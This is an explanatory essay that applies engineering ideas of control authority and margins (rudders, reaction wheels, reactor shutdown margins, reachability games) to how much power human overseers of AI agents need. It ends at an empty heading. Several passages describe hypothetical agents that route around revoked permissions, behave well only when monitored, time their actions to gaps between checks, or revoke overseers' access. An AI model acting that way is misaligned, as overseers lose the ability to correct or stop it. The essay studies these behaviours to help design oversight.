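# How much power to intervene AI oversight needs: control authority, margins and their limits

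## What control authority is, and what it means for AI oversight

Control authority is an engineering term for the largest corrective effect that a control can have in a given condition. For example, if one engine of a twin-engined aircraft fails, the other pushes the aircraft round towards the dead side, and the pilot uses the rudder to counter the push. The aircraft may still turn even if the rudder works properly and is fully deflected, because the force it generates also depends on its size and the speed of the air across it. Below a certain speed, according to SKYbrary's *Minimum Control Speed (air) (Vmca)*, that force is too small to hold the heading.

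People who oversee AI systems can end up in the same position. A stop button may work whenever someone presses it and still act too slowly, or on too little of what the system is doing, to prevent the harm. Overseers can therefore have the power to intervene without having enough of it. Writers on AI governance have mostly described how much is enough in loose terms, such as "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, complain that the EU's AI Act included human oversight without clearly defining what it requires.

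### The engineering terms

Pilots training on twin-engine aircraft deliberately find the limit of the rudder. *Flying Light Twins Safely* (Carlson, 2001), a booklet for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the exercise. At least 3,000 feet above the ground, the pilot pulls the left engine back to idle, sets the right one to takeoff power and slows down by about a knot each second. As the pull to the left grows, the pilot adds right rudder, which at first counters it. Eventually the rudder has no travel left and the aircraft starts to yaw uncontrollably. Engineers call this state saturation, meaning that the mechanism is at its limit and more demand brings no more correction. To recover, the pilot cuts power on the right engine and lowers the nose.

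A disturbance is anything that pushes the outcome away from the acceptable range. In this exercise, the disturbance is the lopsided thrust, and cutting the power works because it reduces that thrust.

A published minimum control speed also assumes particular conditions, including full takeoff power, the landing gear up, the centre of gravity in its least favourable place and a bank of no more than five degrees towards the working engine. Carlson warns that with the wings level, a pilot may lose directional control almost 20 knots above the published speed. The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which someone claims that control is sufficient, and a figure for control authority means little without one.

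The authority margin is the available authority minus the required authority, as a percentage of the required authority, in the worst condition of the envelope. A designer can increase it by adding authority or by reducing how much is required. A bigger tail adds authority but makes the aircraft heavier and more expensive. Reduced takeoff thrust lowers the requirement, and SKYbrary notes that the same rudder can then hold the aircraft straight at a lower speed.

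A pilot's leg strength can limit control authority before the rudder reaches full deflection. Test pilots look for the minimum speed at full deflection or at a set pedal force, whichever comes first. An older certification rule in a text from the FAA (2022) allowed no more than 150 pounds of force.

### The terms applied to AI

An overseer is the person, team or automated mechanism that watches an AI system and can intervene, meaning act to change what the system does. The overseer's control authority is the largest corrective effect that interventions can have in a given condition. It saturates when, for example, every reviewer is busy and the next alert has to wait. Disturbances include bad input data, outages, malicious users and the AI system's own actions. The system's own actions will often be the main thing to correct.

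The concept of an operating envelope applies to AI oversight with little change. Manheim and Homewood note that automatic flight guidance has specified limits of altitude, speed and weather. They also describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who could take the wheel in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. If the owner starts using the car to carry children, who cannot take over, that safeguard is gone. The car has not changed, but it now runs outside the conditions in which anyone claimed the oversight would be enough.

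### The oversight loop

Control authority has no effect until someone notices a problem and decides to act. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split decision-making in two, so that overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In their example, a radiologist spots a false finding from an AI tool that reads scans, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Someone more senior who sees a pattern of such errors across many patients may suspend the tool for the affected conditions.

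A loop can fail even when the means of intervention are adequate. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. According to Chin and colleagues, the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or to predict her path. Stronger brakes would not have corrected those errors. A shortage of control authority is the opposite failure, in which overseers see the problem and make the right decision, but nothing they can do is sufficient.

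### What each intervention can change

Interventions differ in what they reach, and each leaves something untouched.

| Intervention | What it changes | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks one proposed action before it takes effect | Actions that never came up for review; the tendency behind the proposal |
| Correction | Replaces a wrong output or repairs its result | What other people or programs have already done in reliance on the error |
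| Pause | Holds back new actions and keeps the work in progress | Past actions; requests already on their way to other systems |
| Removal of permissions | Closes off a class of actions, such as payments, while other work continues | Harm through the permissions that remain |
| Rollback | Returns records or software to an earlier state | Effects outside the stored records, such as a leaked file |
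| Shutdown | Ends the system's operation | Earlier harm; the needs of anyone who depended on the system |
| Retraining | Alters how the system behaves in future cases | The decision in hand |

An intervention's control authority depends on the outcome it is meant to affect and on when it is used, so shutdown is not always the strongest of these interventions. Shutting a system down cannot recall an email it has already sent, but a veto a minute earlier would have stopped the email from going out. Removing permissions is most like reducing takeoff thrust, because it makes the possible disturbance smaller and so leaves the overseer less to counteract.

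Gaube and colleagues also count flagging a case and escalating a decision as interventions. Both can be useful, but on their own they only pass the problem to someone else while the system keeps running, so they fit better under deciding than under intervening.

The value of a review after the event depends on whether the harm is reversible. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud, which a bank sometimes discovers late but still in time to reverse the transaction. If nobody can undo the harm, the review can only help to prevent the next case.

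### Three meanings of "control"

In this literature, "control" has at least three meanings, and arguments about oversight mix them. It can mean permission, as in a military definition that Chin and colleagues cite, where control is the authority a commander exercises over subordinate organisations. It can also mean causal power, as in a definition from management research that Manheim and Homewood quote: the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Chin and colleagues themselves define control by success, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

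The right to stop an AI system doesn't guarantee the access needed to stop it, or that stopping it will prevent harm. A compliance officer may have the right to halt a system but no account on the server where it runs, while an engineer may have the account but no right to use it. Even if someone with both stops the system, the damage can continue because the system has already sent its orders to a supplier. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

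Despite its name, control authority is a matter of causal power rather than permission. Lack of permission can limit what an overseer gets done, just as a pilot's leg strength can limit control of an aircraft. The purpose of this power is to achieve the overseer's goals, but achieving them is weak evidence of having it. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that would be met anyway from their definition, because nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Similarly, a year without trouble from an AI system is very little evidence that its owners could have dealt with any.

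Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight. They define control as technical and operational measures that prevent failures, either before the system runs or while it is running. Oversight works after the event or through policy and governance, to detect failures, remedy them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. An alarm for unusual behaviour counts as oversight, while a person who responds to it by blocking the action is using a control. They therefore conclude that preventive oversight needs control. It follows that a company that only keeps logs and audits them each month has no authority over an action under way, however good its auditors are.

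Oversight and control are not always clearly separate. Manheim and Homewood concede that an inspector at the end of a factory line can count as part of the production system or as an outside check on it, depending on where management draws the boundary. An overseer who can both watch and intervene does some of both.

### Approving each action, or supervising a running system

The overseer's place in the process also matters. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person who must approve an action to a gate, and a person who supervises a running system to a switch. Nothing happens at a gate without the person, whereas a system with a switch produces its outputs by default and the person can step in to prevent or change them. An older scale of automation levels places the two next to each other, as if the difference were small. At level five the computer acts if a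 human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that these levels differ in kind, and they seem right when the question is how much authority an overseer needs, because if the overseer doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six.

Adding approval gates everywhere does not guarantee oversight. A person who clicks "approve" on everything has a great deal of causal power but never uses it, and Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. In their account, human oversight requires someone outside the process who is prepared and has a real capacity to reduce risk.

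The same system can contain both arrangements. Their example is a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to intervene. People can still influence the braking by setting the trigger distances beforehand and revising them after seeing how the car behaved. Limits like these can work where live supervision fails, but they only constrain the range of future decisions, not the decision being made.

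### A company with 3,000 agents

In an invented example, a company runs 3,000 software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. They have live permissions, so their actions take effect in real systems immediately. They answer customers, issue refunds, pay suppliers and edit records, and some change the company's own software. Six people are on duty to oversee them. Payments above a set sum wait for one of the six to approve them (a gate), and everything else goes ahead unless someone stops it (a switch). The team can correct a record, take away a permission, pause one agent or all of them, restore last night's copy of the database, and shut down the whole fleet. An automated monitor raises alerts and can pause an agent on its own.

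The team will often face isolated errors. An agent might refund the wrong customer, or promise a discount against company policy, as an Air Canada chatbot did in a case that Chin and colleagues mention. One person notices the error, corrects it and perhaps narrows that agent's permissions. The radiologist's false finding is also an isolated error. Correcting such errors requires only an intervention that reaches the error and a person with the time and knowledge to use it.

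A faulty update might instead make several hundred agents misread the same invoice field on the same morning. Each error would be easy to fix alone, but the team may still fail because it has to fix them all at once. Chin and colleagues compare this to a company that can answer one freedom-of-information request but not 1,000 by the legal deadline. They also point to courts and research journals swamped with AI-generated evidence and submissions, each of which can be easy to handle by itself.

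Some harm happens faster than people can react. An agent with access to the company's software could delete records or send them outside before any of the six has finished reading the alert. Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection as an example of a process too fast for live human oversight, so designers build in the limits beforehand. They also note that when a language model changes code in a complex system, even the developers often do not understand the effects, so watching it happen does not help much. For behaviour of this kind, the company depends on its automated monitor and on the permissions it withheld.

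The hardest behaviour to plan for is the kind that works against the intervention. An agent that has lost its permission to pay suppliers might pass the job to another agent that still has it. It need not be hostile, since an agent built to finish its task may treat the missing permission as an obstacle. Other agents might behave well only while they are being monitored. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of monitors, and behaviour that adapts to them, among the capabilities that could enable a loss of control. The rudder analogy fails here, because an engine does not push harder when the pilot presses the pedal. The authority available over such agents may shrink once the team begins to use it, and a good record of stopping compliant agents is poor evidence that the team could stop these ones.

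## How engineers size the power to intervene

Engineers who build spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear reactors decide how strong a control must be before anyone relies on it. They can quantify this because they know roughly what the control will have to counteract. An AI agent that finds a way around a lost permission is much harder to predict, so it helps to check the assumptions behind each of the engineers' numbers before applying it to AI oversight.

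### Spacecraft: torque to spare

Many spacecraft turn with reaction wheels, which are heavy rotors driven by electric motors. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. The turning force is called torque, and Starin and Eterno, in *Attitude Determination and Control Systems*, give a simple rule for how much of it the wheels need:

control torque = worst-case disturbance torque × margin factor

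Engineers can estimate the worst case because only three or four disturbances matter for a typical satellite in Earth orbit. They are the uneven pull of gravity across its body, the Earth's magnetic field, the pressure of sunlight and, in low orbits, drag from the thin air.

Starin and Eterno calculate the torques on FireSat II, a fictional satellite 700 kilometres up. In normal use the magnetic field causes the largest disturbance, at 0.000021 newton metres, and gravity adds less than a tenth of that. If the satellite tilts 30 degrees to look off to the side, the torque from gravity grows about 25 times, to 0.000037 newton metres, and becomes the largest. Typical reaction wheels can produce between 0.01 and 1 newton metre, so even the weakest can produce more than 200 times the torque needed to resist either disturbance. The satellite also needs torque to manoeuvre, and turning it 30 degrees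 in ten minutes takes about 0.00029 newton metres, nearly eight times the largest disturbance.

A wheel also needs enough capacity to store the angular momentum it absorbs. If sunlight always pushes from the same side, the wheel has to spin faster and faster to resist it, until it saturates at its top speed. For a second fictional design, a group of communications satellites, Starin and Eterno calculate that a wheel must store 0.06 newton metre seconds. They choose wheels that hold 1.0, about 17 times as much, partly so that the thrusters have to slow the wheels down less often. An oversight team can also reach its capacity if alerts keep arriving slightly faster than it clears them.

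The best-known percentages in this field cover a different uncertainty, which is how heavy the spacecraft will turn out to be. Under Rule 1.31 of NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), designers should allow for the spacecraft's expected growth when they choose actuators, the devices such as wheels and thrusters that produce the corrective force. This is because early estimates of the spacecraft's mass and inertia (its resistance to being turned) can be very uncertain. If FireSat II's inertia grew by 50% during development, making the same turn in the same time would need 50% more torque.

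Earlier editions recommended a margin of 100% in phase A (concept development), 50% in phase B (preliminary design) and 25% in phase C (final design). The 2025 edition keeps these figures only in a note and accepts that other ways of estimating growth may give different ones. The percentages fall because engineers learn more about what they are building. With AI systems, the margin may shrink for a worse reason, as the system becomes more capable.

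A percentage margin also depends on what the surplus is divided by. If a spacecraft needs 100 watts and has 200, its margin is 100% of the requirement. NASA Goddard divides by the available power instead, which makes the same surplus 50%. For mass, it divides by the current estimate of the hardware's mass before any allowance for growth. Anyone who claims a 50% margin for an oversight team should say what they divided by.

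### Why enough force does not make a stable loop

A spacecraft can have plenty of torque and still swing back and forth out of control. Its controller measures an error, commands a correction and measures again. If the correction arrives half a swing late, it pushes the spacecraft the way it is already going. Stronger reaction wheels, which supply the torque, do not fix this, and a controller that uses their extra strength to make larger corrections can make it worse.

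Rule 1.30 therefore sets separate limits for stability, of at least 6 decibels of gain margin and 30 degrees of phase margin. Gain is how strongly the loop reacts to an error. Suppose an error of a certain frequency comes back round the loop half a cycle late and half its original size. It dies away, but it would keep going if it came back at full size. The formula in ECSS's *Control performance guidelines* (2010), a handbook from the European space standards body, turns that gap into decibels:

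gain margin = −20 log₁₀(0.5) ≈ 6 dB

A 6-decibel gain margin means that the loop could react about twice as strongly before becoming unstable. Phase margin measures how much extra delay the loop can tolerate, as a fraction of a 360-degree cycle. A margin of 30 degrees is a twelfth of a cycle, so if the relevant swing takes 60 seconds, the loop can tolerate another five seconds of delay.

Human oversight can go wrong in this way too. Suppose a team slows its refund agents whenever the queue of disputed refunds gets long, but relies on a report that is several hours old. It may slow the agents after the queue has cleared, then release them just as the queue fills again. The team already has enough authority, so fresher reports or gentler corrections would help more than greater power to slow the agents.

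ECSS classes stability margins as properties of the loop itself, independent of the size of the disturbance, so they cannot replace a calculation of force. A loop may pass the standard stability test with reaction wheels far too small for the job. The test assumes the wheels can deliver whatever the controller commands, which is no longer true once they saturate.

The margins of 6 decibels and 30 degrees are partly inherited from analogue controllers. According to ECSS, engineers first needed such margins because these controllers drifted with heat and age. Digital controllers removed most of that uncertainty, but engineers kept the margins because spacecraft became harder to model as they acquired large flexible panels and more sloshing fuel. *GN&C Engineering Best Practices For Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems*, by Dennehy, Lebsock and West, recommends 12 decibels and 45 degrees at the preliminary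 design review, and 6 and 30 at the later critical design review. It also recommends counting the delay before a command reaches an actuator, rounded up to a whole number of control cycles.

A margin requirement needs to state which versions of the system it covers. ECSS calls the usual requirement, a gain margin better than 6 decibels, "extremely ambiguous". It might apply only to the spacecraft as designed, with the margin absorbing any differences in the real one, or to every version of the spacecraft that the uncertainties allow, which is much harder to achieve. ECSS suggests stating the range of values covered. A project could require the full margin for likely values and, for example, 3 decibels and 15 degrees for more extreme ones. Likewise, an AI company that claims its team can stop twice as many agents as necessary should say whether the claim covers only the agents it tested or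 also later updates.

### Aircraft: the same rudder at a lower speed

Designers of multi-engine aircraft have to allow for an engine failure at low airspeed, as Albright explains in a guide to flying with asymmetrical thrust. A failure is harder to handle at low speed because rudder force grows with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the same deflection gives a quarter of the force, while the working engine can still push at full power.

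Suppose that at 100 knots full rudder exactly balances the working engine. If the thrust and the rudder stay the same, full rudder produces 21% more force than needed at 110 knots and 19% less than needed at 90.

To certify a small twin-engine aircraft, a test pilot must show that after one engine suddenly stops, the resulting turn can be halted within 20 degrees of the original heading, according to an FAA safety booklet. The pilot may use full rudder and the same five degrees of bank. The corresponding rule for large transport aircraft, reprinted by LegalFix, also forbids designs that require exceptional skill, alertness or strength from the pilot.

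The transport rule does not let the pilot reduce power on the working engines either. In Carlson's training exercise, the pilot recovers by cutting that power. But a crew that has just taken off may need all of it to climb, so the aircraft has to be controllable without cutting it. Oversight planners could apply the same standard. If a hospital can't work without an AI system, they should not count switching it off as available authority for when it misbehaves.

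The transport rule caps the minimum control speed at 1.13 times the reference stall speed, a measure of how slowly the aircraft can fly before its wings lose lift. Without the cap, a manufacturer could pass with a small rudder by declaring a high minimum control speed. The cap applies even with the worst thrust and balance, so the designer has to provide enough tail and rudder to meet it. AvioConsult, a flight-test consultancy, describes how manufacturers use the minimum control speed when they design the tail and then establish the speed in test flights. Under a companion rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Minimum control speed*, that speed also becomes an operating limitation for the pilot.

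Some requirements also limit how long a control can take to work. When test pilots demonstrate minimum control speeds for landing, the FAA (2014) rules require enough control to roll the aircraft 20 degrees away from the dead engine within five seconds.

The minimum control speed concerns only control of direction. An FAA handbook points out that the aircraft need not be able to climb at that speed, so a pilot could hold a heading and still descend into the ground. Similarly, a company might have ample power to stop bad payments but almost none to stop a leak of customer data, and a single figure for "oversight" would hide the difference.

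### Nuclear reactors: assume the best rod is stuck

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons and keep the chain reaction going. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them slows the reaction. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is above or below the point at which the reaction just sustains itself. The shutdown margin is how far below that point the reactor would be with the control rods in.

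When engineers calculate a reactor's shutdown margin, they pessimistically assume that the control rod with the largest effect is stuck outside the core.

In a made-up example, a reactor's control rods can together remove 10 units of reactivity, the strongest rod accounts for 2 of them, and shutdown requires removing 6. With every rod working, the margin is 4 units, or 67% of the requirement. With the strongest rod stuck, it falls to 2 units, or 33%. Leaving out an average rod instead could overstate the margin, because any rod could stick, including the strongest.

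A reactor may be hardest to keep shut down well after the control rods go in. In common water-cooled reactors, reactivity tends to rise as the core cools. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, also builds up for some hours after shutdown and then decays, leaving the rods with more reactivity to offset. Engineers therefore have to check the cold core without xenon as well as the hot core at the moment of shutdown, and allow for changes as the fuel burns.

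All this is possible because operators can measure the rods' effect. After refuelling, they can run the reactor at very low power, move groups of rods and compare the measured effect with the calculated one. The calculation also depends on the rods reducing reactivity as they enter, but at Chernobyl they initially did not.

### Limits on the automation itself

An automatic controller can itself cause a disturbance. NASA Goddard reports that thruster faults have spun up spacecraft several times, generally far too fast for the spacecraft to recover. Sometimes a thruster fires the wrong way because someone has mixed up a sign in the software or wiring. Rule 1.19 therefore recommends that, where possible, fault protection stop the thrusters while the spacecraft can still recover by other means. It also suggests a time limit for the thrusters' first use in space.

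A thruster that fires by mistake can leave little time to intervene. On the FireSat II satellite, each thruster produces 5 newtons of force and sits half a metre from the centre of mass. By Starin and Eterno's figures, one thruster needs only 7.4 seconds to add as much angular momentum as the satellite's large momentum wheel stores in normal operation. If it fired for a minute, it would add far more than the wheel can absorb.

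The Clementine spacecraft had just finished mapping the Moon when, according to Dennehy and colleagues, its onboard software crashed and the computer fired the thrusters for 11 minutes. A software timer was supposed to cut off long firings, but it ran on the computer that had crashed. The mission was lost because Clementine was left spinning at 80 revolutions per minute with no fuel to stop.

The team behind NEAR, a later asteroid mission, learned from this and wired its timer into the hardware. When NEAR had its own emergency, its thrusters fired thousands of times while it was out of contact, but the timer cut each firing off after a fraction of a second. NEAR survived and reached its asteroid on a second attempt.

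Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when automation has too much authority over an aircraft carrying people. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, where the air pushes less strongly on the tail, and let it move the stabiliser much further. The problem is the same as with the rudder, except that Boeing gave the extra movement to software.

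As delivered, MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on their control columns. But MCAS could move the stabiliser again after they released the switches, so the limit on each movement did not limit the total.

Pilots could also cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. Cutting the power stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where MCAS had put it. Higher speed makes a rudder more effective, but it made the hand wheel, the pilots' last means of correction, harder to turn because the air pressed harder on the tail. When the pilots pulled back to keep the nose up, the raised elevator added to the load on the wheel. In the 2019 crash, the Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power and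 then could not move the stabiliser enough by hand.

The thruster rule and the 737 MAX point to the same requirement. The remaining controls must be able to undo, even in the worst condition, everything the automation can do before someone stops it, including repeated actions. Designers can meet this requirement by giving people stronger controls, but giving the automation less power is often easier.

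### Which assumptions hold for AI

Each of these calculations starts with a limit on the disturbance, such as the maximum pressure of sunlight or the maximum thrust of an engine. Nobody can write a similarly short list of everything 3,000 software agents might do wrong, but a company can create some limits. Suppose each of 200 agents may make at most 20 payments an hour, of up to $500 each. If the payment system enforces both limits, the agents cannot pay out more than $2 million in an hour, whatever goes wrong with them. MCAS shows why limiting repetition matters as much as limiting size. These limits don't prevent other kinds of harm, such as a leaked file.

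The idea of a worst credible condition is harder to transfer to AI oversight. An aircraft designer can search combinations of thrust, weight, speed and balance for the worst one, and a test pilot can then fly it. A company can rehearse some bad conditions too, such as a faulty update that reaches every agent on a night when only two people are on duty. But agents built on language models respond to text, and nobody can rank every possible message from harmless to worst. The company can therefore claim a margin only for the conditions it has named, and it should expect to meet others.

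The stuck-rod rule needs little adaptation. The company should assume that its most effective safeguard has failed and ask whether the rest would be enough. In the example of six overseers, that safeguard is probably the automated monitor that can pause an agent by itself. If the six could not contain a faulty update without it, they have no margin.

Planning for the loss of only one safeguard may still be too optimistic. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its motion, so that one could take over if the other failed. Dennehy and colleagues report that both failed because they ran the same software, and the rocket broke up. Two AI monitors built on the same model might likewise miss the same behaviour, so the company should assume that it loses both.

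Engineers also assume that the disturbance does not adapt to the controller. This assumption is reasonable for many AI failures. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice will usually keep misreading it the same way while someone fixes the problem. The assumption does not hold for agents that work around an intervention.

Spacecraft have no goals, but their engineers still guard against one version of this problem. NASA Goddard tells engineers to avoid any design in which a spacecraft can switch off its own command receiver. A company can similarly keep its agents from editing their own permissions or the monitor's settings, but an agent could still reduce its overseers' authority in ways the company hasn't thought of.

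## When authority is sufficient: a formal definition

Control theorists can model a disturbance that adapts to the controller as an opponent in a game. The controller, here the overseer, wins if the system stays in the acceptable range for the whole period. Control authority is sufficient in a given state if the overseer can win from that state whatever the disturbance does.

The opponent need not have a goal. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of a standard method for solving such games, uses the example of two aircraft. One pilot tries to avoid a collision, and the other aircraft is treated as the disturbance because its pilot might do anything. The backward reachable set contains every state that could lead to a collision even if the first pilot flies as well as possible.

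For an AI system, the state might include which agents are running, what permissions they hold and how many records they have damaged. The game must also limit what the overseer and the disturbance can each do, because no overseer could withstand a disturbance that can do anything.

### Safe sets and kernels

The safe set contains every state from which the overseer can guarantee a win. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) gives a definition that amounts to this:

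safe set = { x : for every γ there is an a such that the path from x under a and γ[a] avoids failure }

Here x is the starting state and a is the overseer's course of action over time. The disturbance responds to the overseer according to a rule, γ, and γ[a] is its response to a. From any state outside the safe set, some rule for the disturbance defeats every possible course of action, so even a more skilled overseer with the same powers would lose.

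The order of "for every" and "there is" determines what each side knows when it acts. The overseer picks a course of action knowing the disturbance's rule. But the rule can respond to each intervention immediately, and *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) notes that the disturbance still has a slight advantage. When the two sides move in discrete steps, the cautious choice is to let the disturbance go second. For the company with 3,000 agents, that would mean assuming the agents know they have lost a permission before they choose their next action.

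The Hamilton-Jacobi method finds the safe set by working backwards from failure. For each state, it calculates how close the system would come to failure if both sides played as well as they could. The edge of the safe set is where this distance reaches zero.

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within constraints, has a similar concept called the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes it as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. This version has no opponent. Adding a disturbance turns it into the discriminating kernel, which *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) shows is identical to the safe set.

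A state can be acceptable now and still lie outside the kernel. A car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h, ten metres away, has not crashed yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash. Overseers who wait for visible harm can also intervene too late, so they need to know where the edge of the kernel is.

### Why Kalman controllability is not enough

Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept of controllability to control engineering around 1960. A system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in a finite time. A linear system with n state variables, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Roughly, the input must be able to influence every independent way in which the state can change.

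The test includes no limit on the input u and no disturbance. An aircraft flying too slowly for its rudder to hold a heading can still pass, because the rudder has some effect and the test puts no limit on how far it can deflect. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves for a simple equation that unlimited control can bring the system back from any starting point, however unstable the system is. It also proves that if control is limited at all, an unstable system has some starting points from which it can't be recovered.

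In another way, Kalman's test requires too much. Overseers only need to keep an AI system out of unacceptable states, not steer it into every possible one. A system that they can only stop might fail the test and still be safe to run.

In *Respect the unstable*, Stein (2003) warned control engineers about the combination of instability and saturation, and wrote that inadequate control of unstable systems had led to deaths. He also complained that the field increasingly worshipped abstract results at the expense of their physical consequences. The same complaint applies to calling an AI system "controllable" without giving a figure for how much control is available.

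### A worked example

Suppose the company's agents copy data from one another's records, so that corrupted records produce more corrupted records. Let x be the number of corrupted records, in thousands. It changes according to

dx/dt = ax + u + d

The term ax is the spread from existing errors, u is the effect of the repair team, and d is new corruption from outside, such as a supplier's bad data. The team can repair at most U thousand records a minute, and at most D thousand corrupted records a minute arrive from outside.

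In the worst case the outside source delivers D every minute while the team repairs at full speed. The number of corrupted records then changes at a rate of ax + D − U, and it falls only if

x < (U − D)/a

This is the edge of the safe set, which lies at 4,000 records when a = 0.1 per minute, D = 0.1 and U = 0.5. The team can catch up if fewer records are corrupted, but above that number the corruption grows faster than they can repair it, and the gap widens each minute.

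Now suppose that the team does not start until T minutes after the corruption reaches a level x₀. Without any repairs, it grows to

x(T) = (x₀ + D/a)·exp(aT) − D/a

The team can recover only if U exceeds a·x(T) + D. Substituting the formula for x(T) makes the separate D terms cancel, which leaves

U > (a·x₀ + D)·exp(aT)

The table uses the same a and D and starts from 1,000 corrupted records (x₀ = 1).

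| Delay before repairs start | Corrupted records by then | Required U (thousand a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 minutes | 4,400 | 0.54 |
| 20 minutes | 13,800 | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes | 39,200 | 4.0 |

The required repair rate doubles with every seven minutes of delay. Doubling the team's repair rate therefore allows only seven more minutes of delay, whether the team starts at 500 records a minute or 5,000. Cutting the delay by half an hour has the same effect as increasing authority 20-fold.

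Recovery is also slow when authority is barely sufficient. After a ten-minute delay, a team that repairs 600 records a minute needs another 22 minutes to clear the backlog, while one that repairs 1,200 needs about five.

These figures only cover whether the team can eventually recover. If the company can't tolerate more than 3,000 corrupted records at once, it has about seven minutes to respond. A later response would miss that requirement, even if the team could eventually repair every record.

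This is a toy model. Real corruption would slow down as the agents ran out of good records to spoil, and real harm is rarely a single number. Some harm can't be repaired at any speed. The exponential term also assumes that existing harm causes more harm. If a is zero, and errors only arrive from outside, the team needs to repair just over D thousand a minute, however late it starts. Starting later still leaves a longer backlog, but it doesn't make recovery impossible. Anyone deciding how much power oversight needs should therefore find out early whether the harm spreads by itself.

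### The authority margin

The required authority in a condition is the smallest amount that would be sufficient there. In the example, it is (a·x₀ + D)·exp(aT), and the available authority is U. Writing R(c) for the required authority and A(c) for the available authority in condition c, the authority margin is

margin = minimum over every c in the envelope of [A(c) − R(c)] / R(c) × 100%

Suppose the team can always repair 800 records a minute. During the day it responds immediately, so its margin is 300%. In the evening it takes ten minutes to respond, and the margin is 47%. At night it takes 30 minutes and has only a fifth of the capacity it needs, so the margin is −80%. The three margins average 89%, but the company would lose control of a fault that started at night, because the team can't use its spare daytime capacity then.

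An average is reasonable when gains in one condition make up for losses in another. A company that occasionally refunds the wrong customer can compare the yearly cost of those mistakes with the cost of more reviewers. Averaging is not reasonable for a loss the company would not survive, or one that keeps growing past the point of recovery.

The condition with the lowest margin is not always the one with the worst harm. During a database backup, the team might respond immediately but be able to repair only 150 records a minute. It needs to repair 200, so its margin is −25%, even though this looked like the easiest condition.

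Because the formula takes a minimum over the envelope, a narrower envelope can also give a higher margin. The company could raise its calculated margin from −80% to 47% by leaving out the night and the backups, without gaining any actual authority.

### Harder cases

An agent might watch its overseers and choose when to act. Suppose the team checks for corruption every 20 minutes and starts repairs as soon as it finds some. A fault that begins at a random moment goes undetected for ten minutes on average, and a ten-minute delay requires 540 repairs a minute. An agent that starts just after a check gets the full 20 minutes, which raises the requirement to nearly 1,500 repairs a minute. The definition already covers this case, because its minimum accounts for the longest gap between checks as long as the company includes that gap in its envelope.

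The game also allows the disturbance to react. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), for example, it can respond to the control applied so far but cannot anticipate future control. An agent that has read the duty roster, however, knows something about the future, so the game should include the roster as a limit on what the overseer can do at each hour.

An agent that reduces U itself, for instance by revoking the repair team's access to the database, is harder to deal with. Once U falls below D, the formula for the edge of the safe set gives a negative number, so no level of corruption is recoverable. If the company counts this among the things the agents might do, its authority is insufficient everywhere. If the company rules it out, the margin is only as reliable as whatever stops the agents from doing it.

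If the growth rate a is unknown but lies between 0.05 and 0.2 per minute, a team that responds immediately needs between 150 and 300 repairs a minute, so it can plan for 300. After a 30-minute delay, the range is about 670 to 121,000 repairs a minute. Knowing the growth rate therefore matters much less when the response is fast. If a has no upper limit, no finite repair rate is sufficient after a delay.

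Engineers face a milder version of this problem with racing cars, because grip varies. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of the unsafe states for a range of road shapes, friction levels and disturbance sizes. They used it on a full-scale vehicle near its handling limit, where lap times varied by only 3.1% across three versions. An AI company could prepare for a range of growth rates in the same way, but it would have to estimate the actual rate while the harm was spreading.

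Interventions can also draw on the same resource. Suppose corruption breaks out in three separate databases, each with the same figures as before, and a single team can repair 500 records a minute in total. If the company checks each database separately, each needs 200 repairs a minute and the team's margin is 150%. Two at once need 400, which cuts the margin to 25%, and all three need 600, which is more than the team can repair. Likewise, if pausing an agent and restoring its records both need the same engineer, the company can't add their effects together.

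### Controllability tests on language models

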